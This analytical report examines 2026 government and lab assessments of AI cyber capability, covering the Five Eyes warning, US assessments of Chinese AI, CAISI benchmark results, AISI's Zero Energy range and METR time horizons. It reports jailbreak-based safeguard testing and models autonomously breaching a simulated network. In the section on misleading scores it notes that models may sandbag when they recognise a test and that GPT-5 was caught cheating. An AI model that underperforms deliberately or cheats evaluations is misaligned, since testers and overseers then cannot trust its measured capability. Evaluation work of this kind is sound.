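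The officials gave a timeframe but not a probability, which PHIA asks British analysts to provide. It is also unclear what they expected to happen in that time. They might have meant that much stronger models would appear, that attackers would get hold of them, or that the damage would become obvious. They also did not say who anticipated this, or which industry's expectations the models would exceed.

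Readers interpreted the Five Eyes statement differently. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available to the public within the year. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) emphasized attacks. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, thought the warning reinforced evidence his committee had heard that China was months or even weeks from matching American AI. The statement does not mention China or public availability, and it describes adversaries as "already" using AI.

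The officials cited no evidence and did not rate their confidence. They may have left out probability words because the British and American scales differ. The six agency heads could have given a numerical probability instead, but they would have needed to agree on a specific prediction first.

Most of the text is advice. The officials urged leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security fixes faster, deal with equipment that no longer gets updates, restrict who can reach critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. They also recommended using AI for defence and conceded that their practical steps "are not new".

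### Was the statement too thin?

Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called the statement "light on details" and mostly a restatement of core security advice. CyberScoop likewise wrote that the guidance had hardly changed in decades, but noted that the agencies' reasoning matched months of warnings from outside experts.

Some of the evidence the agencies left out was public, so secrecy can't fully explain the omission. According to CyberScoop, open-source models had run about six to eight months behind those of the leading companies. If that gap held, a hacking capability found only in restricted models in June 2026 would be free to download between December 2026 and February 2027. The agencies could have published this calculation without exposing a source. The gap in hacking ability may differ from the gap in general ability, but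 readers could at least have challenged the estimate.

CyberScoop also reported that "months" was too long an estimate for some capabilities. The American government had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model after reading a threat report by Amazon, but older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could already do what the report described. The officials did not mention these restrictions. Anthropic had shut off access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, so some of the best tools for finding flaws were unavailable while the agencies were telling defenders to use more AI.

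The security writer Bruce Schneier was more impressed, and called the statement "excellent advice" in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026). He saw the speed of change as the new element, which meant that assumptions about risk could go out of date within months. He wanted similar action on every risk that AI increases. This is a good defence of the statement as guidance, but it does not answer the complaint about evidence, because the advice could be excellent even if the forecast is vague.

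### What New Zealand added

Canada and Australia published the joint text on their own websites. New Zealand's NCSC also published a separate release, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), in which its head, Catriona Robinson, was more definite than the joint statement. She told organisations to prepare for "a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents" and for the resulting disruption to business. People can count incidents, but she gave no probability or date for the increase.

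She also described some of the agency's evidence, which came from its own use of frontier models, talks with the companies that provide them, and work with software vendors that had tested them. A small agency can therefore form its own view of what the models do.

New Zealand's NCSC had relied more on the developer in its earlier explainer. After passing on Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview, the agency stated as fact that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Readers can't tell whether the agency had checked that number or had also taken it from the company.

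### The argument for warning in public

The agencies' case for issuing a warning like the one in June can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is making attackers more capable faster than most organisations realise.
2. Organisations take longer to improve their defences than attackers take to adopt new tools.
3. Many organisations will not act until somebody they trust urges them to.
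4. The recommended measures are worth their cost even if the feared attacks never come.
5. So the agencies should warn people now, before the damage is visible.

There is strong evidence that attackers have better tools available, but weaker evidence that they are using them widely. More than four months after the statement, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. The argument therefore depends on a forecast. The lack of a rise doesn't refute it, because an early warning has to come before attacks increase.

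Installing a security fix may take a day, but replacing a water plant's control system takes years. Horne argued in June that if a flaw is too expensive or difficult to fix in peacetime, it will certainly be too expensive or difficult to fix in war.

A lack of warnings may not be why organisations fail to act. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in 2025 that people already knew how to build secure products but that commercial incentives to do so were "not sufficient". If he is right, a company may understand the danger and still decide that somebody else will bear the cost. Making software companies liable for insecure products, which the British government plans to consult on, would address that problem more directly than another warning. But a public warning can change incentives a little, because directors who ignored it can't later claim to have been surprised.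 In November, Horne told executives that they might have to explain to investors why they had seen the warning signs and done nothing.

The claim that the measures are worthwhile anyway is the agencies' best argument, and the 88 per cent figure supports it. Better passwords and faster fixes stop ordinary criminals as well as those who use AI. However, the argument applies only to measures that are cheap compared with the losses they prevent. A measure is worth buying if

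p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of a serious attack over some period, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, L is the loss from an attack and C is the cost of the measure over the same period.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from a cyber attack in 2025. Suppose a company could lose the same amount and a security measure would halve its risk. If the measure costs £2 million, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2 per cent, so even a "remote chance" could justify it. If it costs £20 million, the chance has to be above about 20 per cent, so the company needs to know whether an attack is "highly unlikely" or merely "unlikely". The June statement gave a board enough information to justify spending £2 million, but not £20 million. Replacing old equipment, one of the five steps that the officials recommended,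 will often be the more expensive kind of measure.

### The costs of false alarms and of silence

False alarms hurt the agencies' credibility more than they waste money, since the resulting spending on basic security is mostly still useful. In June the officials warned of a timeline of months, in November Horne again expected trouble "in the coming months", and in December the NCSC called for action again after AISI's test. Each warning may have been reasonable at the time, but if the danger is always a few months away, nobody can show that a warning was wrong, and busy executives may stop listening.

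A warning can also direct attention to the wrong thing. A frightened board might buy an expensive AI security product but leave an old server on the internet with its default password. The Five Eyes officials tried to prevent this by stressing that success would not come from "having the most tools", but headlines about AI-powered attacks give a different impression.

When agencies withhold a warning, the harm is harder to see because the people affected never learn that somebody could have warned them. The agencies sometimes brief large companies privately, but the NCSC also writes for small firms and sole traders, who will never attend such a briefing. An attack can also harm many people outside the companies that get hacked. The NCSC said that an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service, could have left 500,000 people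 without power if it had succeeded.

Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. If organisations act on a warning and attacks then fail, outsiders see only that the predicted disaster didn't happen. An agency that cares about its reputation might therefore be tempted to warn too little, or to word its warnings so vaguely that they can't be proved wrong.

The agencies were right to issue the June statement, because the basic measures were cheap and many readers had not taken them. Critics were also right that the statement was thin. The agencies could have kept the call to action and added a testable forecast, such as the probability that a freely available model would match Mythos at finding zero-days by the end of the year. In November the NCSC came closer by giving a probability and a date for a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure.

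## US assessments of rival states' AI

In March 2026, American intelligence agencies described China as "the most capable competitor" in AI. Six weeks later, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. Both statements can be true, but only CAISI's includes an estimate of the size of the gap.

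### What the Annual Threat Assessment contains

The agencies' description of rival states' AI comes from ODNI's Annual Threat Assessment. The National Intelligence Council prepares it with all the agencies, and it mainly covers threats over the coming year. The council offers policymakers further detail in classified form, so a vague sentence about China in the public text doesn't prove that the agencies know little.

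AI is far more prominent in the 2026 edition than in the previous two, as Defense One noted, and has its own section ahead of those on space, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. But the earlier editions are more specific about what China can do. The table compares the 2026 text with the chapters on China in ODNI's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) and the 2025 edition (ODNI, 2025).

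| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's aim | To become a science and technology superpower, with AI one of five priorities | "Almost certainly" has a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030 | To displace the US as global AI leader by 2030 |
| China's position | No ranking in AI | World leader in image recognition and mass surveillance | "Most capable competitor" |
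| Military use | China's army is researching AI for missile guidance, finding targets and autonomous systems | The army "probably plans" to use language models for deception and to "enable attack networks" | AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts (no country named) |
| Chips | Can make fairly advanced chips, but will struggle with quality and volume | The same, with research into more advanced ones | No estimate of what China can make |

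The most quoted judgement is about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. In 2025, US analysts were almost certain that China had a strategy to do this. That was easy to establish, because the Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2026, the analysts dropped "almost certainly" and wrote that China "aims" to lead. They did not estimate China's chance of success in either year, although American officials would most want to know that. They also did not define leadership, so both countries could claim to lead in 2030 if China had the most users and the United States had the best models.

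Only two of the 15 sentences in the 2026 edition's AI section describe China's AI in any detail, and none uses a term from ODNI's probability scale. Some state facts and don't need one, while others are forecasts that are almost certain to come true, such as that AI's impact on "all industries and domains will increase during the coming years".

The same analysts were much more precise about other subjects. ODNI reported that al-Qaeda "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, and projected that the missiles threatening the United States would increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The agencies have counted missiles for decades but have no settled unit for counting AI, which is a more likely reason for the lack of numbers on AI than secrecy. Terrorist groups and missile programmes are at least as secretive as Chinese AI companies, several of which let anyone download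 their models.

The sentence about combat names no conflict, so readers can't tell whether America's adversaries, its allies or its own forces used AI. The analysts wrote only that AI "has the potential" to influence cyber operations, although Gabbard told senators about a real extortion case when she presented the assessment.

The analysts also called it "essential" that humans keep control of the machines, and wrote that the risks of AI autonomy require "careful human engineering" before armies and spy agencies deploy AI widely. Gabbard went further, speaking of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". These passages are closer to policy advice than to assessment, and neither Gabbard nor the analysts estimated how likely such a threat was or said whose machines they meant.

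US analysts now write almost nothing about Russian AI. In 2025 they described Russian deepfakes and AI-enabled defences against drones in Ukraine, and judged that AI would "probably" sharpen Russian military tactics. They also noted that Russian chipmakers had mastered only a generation of chips far behind the world's leaders. The 2026 chapter on Russia does not mention AI, and the text does not explain the omission.

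Outside reviewers have been divided. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, complained that the agencies hedged on the most pressing threats, including specific hacking operations already under way. They praised the technology section for connecting AI to the defence of critical infrastructure, although the AI section doesn't mention infrastructure. Defense One criticised the near-absence of disinformation, which had been a major topic in 2024.

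After the 2025 edition came out, a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of having long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military dominance, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. He was responding to the assessment as a whole and did not dispute any particular claim about AI.

The National Security Agency also signed the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, but the warning doesn't name any rival state, so it doesn't help measure China's progress.

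### Model quality, computing power and military use

People who ask how advanced China's AI is may want to know how good its best model is, how much computing power it has, or how its army and security services use AI. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. An army could get a lot of use from a mediocre model built into its weapons, and a company with an excellent model might not have enough chips to serve many customers.

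Public testing is the best way to find out how good a released model is. Most leading Chinese models are "open-weight", which means the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. An intercepted message in which an engineer boasts about a model is much weaker evidence than the model's results on a few hundred tasks. Intelligence is more useful for models that a company has finished but not released, which outside testers can't obtain.

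Computing power is harder to measure from outside than model performance, and a model's test score is a poor guide to it. A company may get a good result from few chips by writing efficient software or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee found in a joint report (November 2026) that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, Chinese test scores overstate how well Chinese companies could do alone.

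Intelligence agencies can photograph data centres from satellites and follow smuggled chips through shipping and payment records, so they should be able to estimate China's computing power better than any model tester can. The 2024 and 2025 editions covered chip manufacturing. In 2025 the analysts reported that Chinese firms were making 7-nanometre chips, a fairly advanced type, with older equipment, and would struggle to make them well in large numbers without machines they could not buy. But the analysts did not estimate how many AI chips China had, and in 2026 they also left out the judgement on manufacturing.

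Intelligence agencies have their clearest advantage in assessing military use. In 2025, US agencies judged that China's army "probably plans" to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks. This is a judgement about intent, which no test of a model can reveal. It is also the most useful sentence about Chinese AI in the three editions, because it specifies an actor, a technology, a purpose and a probability, though it gives no date. Outside researchers can find some evidence in Chinese military journals and tenders, but armies have good reasons to keep their most important uses out of both.

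The House committee's report includes a classified annex and another on Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, and the cyber force of China's army. Politicians wrote the report to make a case for legislation, and in the foreword they compare Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that the United States later paid to remove from its networks. A model test would still miss a link between a company and the army, though finding such a link would not show how good the company's model is.

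Reporters and officials often leave unclear whether they are describing a country's current position in AI or forecasting its future one, which helps explain why their accounts conflict. In March 2026, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counted several organisations in each country "competing near the edge of AI capabilities". In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China in its headline as closing the technology gap. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might drop as much as nine months behind because of pressures that included export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. The first two describe where China stood, while Ahmed's is a forecast based on what Chinese companies need to keep up.

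### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI (2025) then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. British and American testers jointly assessed Moonshot's next model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

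| Chinese model and date of results | American models compared | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Hacking puzzles: 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5. Competition mathematics: 93.1%, against 91.8% |
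| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Harder hacking puzzles: 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. Rewriting software in another language: 44%, against 78% |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Writing exploits: 21.4%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Rewriting software: 41.7%, against 80.1% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (cyber only) | Most capable American models | Steps completed in a simulated attack: 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 |

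The Chinese models nearly match the American ones in mathematics but are much weaker at hacking and at long software tasks. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and it never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any code they liked. The best American models produced one for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in.

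The testers switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to find the most that each model could do. Ordinary users of the American models can't do this, but anybody who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The difference in what a criminal can obtain is therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

### What an eight-month gap means

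CAISI derived its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken different papers. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results, which for the V4 Pro evaluation came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

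GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI converted points into months by finding when the best American models had been at V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The figure therefore measures how long ago American companies were at that level. It is not a forecast of how long Chinese companies will take to reach today's American level, which depends on how fast they improve. The same gap in points also equals fewer months when the American frontier rises faster. A gap of 400 points is eight months if the frontier rises by 50 points a month, but four months if it rises by 100.

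Later results suggest a smaller gap. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This doesn't prove that China was catching up, because earlier American models may have reached the same levels. GLM-5.2 was also far behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, on both cyber tests. If restricted models count, the gap in hacking is considerably more than four months.

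On the same question, the intelligence agencies write that other powers' "robust progress" in AI is "challenging" American advantages. That would be true whether the gap were two months or two years. An official who wants to know how long defenders have before a dangerous capability becomes free to download needs at least a rough number. CAISI's results can provide one for capabilities that benchmarks measure. They can't show whether China's army has adopted the models, and the 2026 assessment doesn't show this either.

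### Objections to CAISI's tests

DeepSeek reported that, on a different set of benchmarks, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, not eight. Developers can choose tests that favor their products, and a government agency could likewise choose tests that make foreign products look bad. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test, which makes it unlikely that it ran the model badly.

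Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI used for V4 Pro were not public, and CAISI had built one of them. Keeping a test private prevents companies from training their models on its questions, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair. V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on a well-known public software test and was 34 points behind on CAISI's private one. Either DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public test or CAISI's test happens to suit American models. Results on the harder hacking puzzles support the first explanation, because that benchmark is public and the gap there is even wider, but not conclusively, since CAISI built that benchmark too and estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the puzzles.

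The choice of subjects also affects the result. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. On the three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so those tests barely distinguish the two models. Most of the measured gap comes from the other subjects, so it matters much less to a school choosing a mathematics tutor than to an agency worried about hacking.

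Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent for writing exploits in its own assessment and 24 per cent on the same benchmark in the Kimi K3 assessment, first published six days later, probably because the testers had changed the set-up. The difference is small next to Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent, but it suggests that a gap of two or three points is too small a basis for ranking models.

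CAISI's summaries need to be read as carefully as intelligence assessments. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 in hacking, although Kimi scored 50.5 per cent to DeepSeek's 36.7 on one of CAISI's two cyber benchmarks. The two models scored the same on the other. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. On ODNI's scale, "probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent, but CAISI isn't required to use that scale, so readers can't assume it meant the same.

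The most serious objection concerns politics. When the first DeepSeek results came out, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The testers had reported real weaknesses. For example, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, against 8 per cent for the American models. But these results are evidence about one company's product at one time, not about foreign AI in general. Ten months later, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

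CAISI's later reports suggest that its staff do publish results that are awkward for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In 2025 they found that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 they found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. British testers also took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, which is a further safeguard because Lutnick has no authority over them.

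Chinese developers continue to dispute the size of the gap. In August 2026, Zhipu said that its new GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. NIST lists GLM-5.3 among the models CAISI has since covered. Zhipu's claim rests on a single benchmark. The company had also placed its previous model, GLM-5.2, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but that model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 in CAISI's private software test.

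## What capability tests measure, and the step from capability to threat

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model had broken into AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 attempts. The NCSC called for a response the same day, but told readers not to treat the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", according to KBY Technologies. The caution is consistent with the perfect score because AISI measured only capability, under conditions its staff had chosen.

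### How companies, governments and researchers test models

AI companies test their own models mainly to decide how to release them. OpenAI's policy for this, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds that trigger extra precautions. The two for hacking are "High" and, above it, "Critical." A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

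OpenAI's early results for GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It rated the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the newer model with tighter safeguards against risky hacking requests and reserved a more permissive version for approved security professionals.

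Companies also test the safeguards. In one set of tests, OpenAI used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, to request forbidden help with hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Unlike tests with the safeguards off, tests like these show what an ordinary customer could get from a model.

AISI usually tests models with their safeguards off. It began with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player exploits a flaw to find hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that the institute moved on to cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders who watch for intruders. In a range, a model has to plan an attack, link many steps and recover when one fails.

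METR, a non-profit research group, publishes its methods, code and data, much as academics do. It measures tasks by how long they take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at most of its tasks. It then runs each model six times on every task.

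All these testers have to decide how much help to give the model. They put it inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and returns the results, and they limit how much text it may produce. A score therefore depends on the scaffold and the text limit as well as the model. A model that succeeds can do the task under those conditions, but one that fails may have failed only because the text limit was too low.

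### Why scores can mislead

A model that recognises it is in a test may hold back, in which case the testers will underestimate it. Recognising a test could also raise a hacking score, because a model that thinks its target is fake might attack more freely. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, using an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that this was unlikely. It also caught the model cheating many times, which would make scores too high. Such a review works only if a model writes down its real reasons.

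Tests also become too easy. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. A perfect score gives testers only a minimum for the model's ability. Anaconda, a software company, reports that the same model solved about 39 per cent of an internal version of the benchmark, built from flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 per cent with nearly twice the budget. Recent flaws are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data, which may explain part of the drop. The newer version may also have been harder.

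Replacing a used-up test is expensive. A research group would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work to time two specialists per task on 50 tasks that take 32 hours each.

A company that grades its own product has mixed incentives, because a high score impresses customers but a finding of serious danger can delay a release or restrict sales. Outside testers provide a partial check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 100 per cent for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent for evading detection, against 51 for the older model. Outside testers can't always publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the group's conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

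### AISI's Zero Energy test

One of AISI's earlier ranges, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. No model had finished it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose results AISI published in April 2026. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear about 37 per cent of the time.

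AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest, which has stronger security and no planted attack route. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build this range, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also describes it. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has three separate systems of Windows accounts, one of them for research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for the administrators with the most access, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for signs of attack.

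The models started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login. AISI gave them the goal of gaining control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering the hash of the main administrator's password, with no hints about how to do it. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that an attacker can often use in place of the password itself.

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
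|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

The most quoted figure, five hours, comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and similar stories. It describes the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Some journalists compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but as Thesis9 points out, this compares attacking a network with building one. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would have needed.

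Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's staff had never seen models work this way in their ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the range to last much longer. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026.

A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent on this range would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so the result leaves some doubt about the true rate. A bigger limitation is that all 12 runs took place on the same network. They are good evidence of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy, but they are a sample of only one company network.

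Several conditions also favoured the models. The range had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to alerts, so nobody was there to remove the intruder during a typical 15-hour run. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes logins harder to steal, because it worked badly in the simulation. The computers had none of the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

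The worst problem was a misconfigured router that let the models fake connections from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, like an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test that kind of attacker separately from one who starts outside.

The small network had no cloud systems, real users or forgotten old equipment, which could have helped the models by leaving less to search or hindered them by leaving less to exploit.

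AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have achieved more with a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide. That is true of what the models could do on this range, but less clearly true of real networks, where an attacker would usually have no such head start and might face defenders.

Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", yet the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Irregular and AISI may have meant different things by "hardened", or the head start and long runs may explain the model's success. OpenAI's Critical threshold also depends on what "hardened" means. AISI believes its results support the rating, but one could reasonably object that a network with a faulty router and no active defenders was not a hardened target.

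### What the NCSC concluded

Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's blog post that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency's more specific claims, as reported by KBY Technologies, go beyond what the test showed, some further than others.

| NCSC claim | Support from the Zero Energy test | Other evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The result is "a significant step up in cyber capability" | Strong, since two models succeeded where an older one always failed | Results for other companies' models |
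| It is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks | Weak | Data on how well those networks are defended |
| Such attacks would likely be detectable | None, because nobody was trying to detect them | Tests with active defenders |
| Comparable ability will likely reach open-weight models during 2027 | None | The trend in the gap between open-weight and leading models |

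"Possible – perhaps likely" is not a yardstick term, and "a proportion" has no minimum, so the claim would be true if the models could break into one network in a hundred. The claim is still plausible. The NCSC particularly had in mind organisations that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections, or of its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. AISI's April result is better evidence for this claim than the December one, because The Last Ones represented a weakly defended network.

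Irregular's results give some support to the claim about detection. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws but no better at avoiding detection.

The NCSC based its claim about open-weight models on AISI's reporting that they trail the frontier by four to six months. If that gap holds, a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would be free to download between mid-March and mid-May 2027. The NCSC's forecast of "likely" during 2027 is cautious by comparison. That caution may be justified, since the Chinese models that CAISI tested were further behind in hacking than in mathematics.

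The NCSC also told IT teams to install fixes on systems exposed to the internet "within hours (rather than days)". The test provides little evidence about these systems, because the setup error let the models bypass them. The agency's record of real incidents is better evidence for the advice.

The NCSC also helped review the range's security design, and in its post it interpreted AISI's result without adding a second test. An analyst who later treated the two publications as independent confirmation would be counting one test twice, as happens in circular reporting.

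### METR's time horizons

METR tries to place models on a scale, which a pass or fail on one network cannot do. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. It is not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR fits a curve to each model's results that can be written as

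p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose that h is 27 hours and k is 1. The model would then have an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of 6 hours 45 minutes, but a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An attacker who gets many tries can live with a 50 per cent success rate. One who must not be noticed may need something nearer 99.

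*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had gone from about one hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR needed harder tasks because measurements on its earlier set were unreliable above 16 hours.

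A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly a tenfold increase in a year and a hundredfold increase in two. The NCSC's assessments look about two years ahead, so its analysts need to estimate this rate of change at least as much as they need to know what current models can do.

The rate at which time horizons double is better supported than the horizons. METR estimates how long most tasks take humans by averaging the times of successful attempts, and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

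Difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

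Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like those of the Celsius scale. If so, nobody can establish how big a "step change" is. AISI, for example, describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference.

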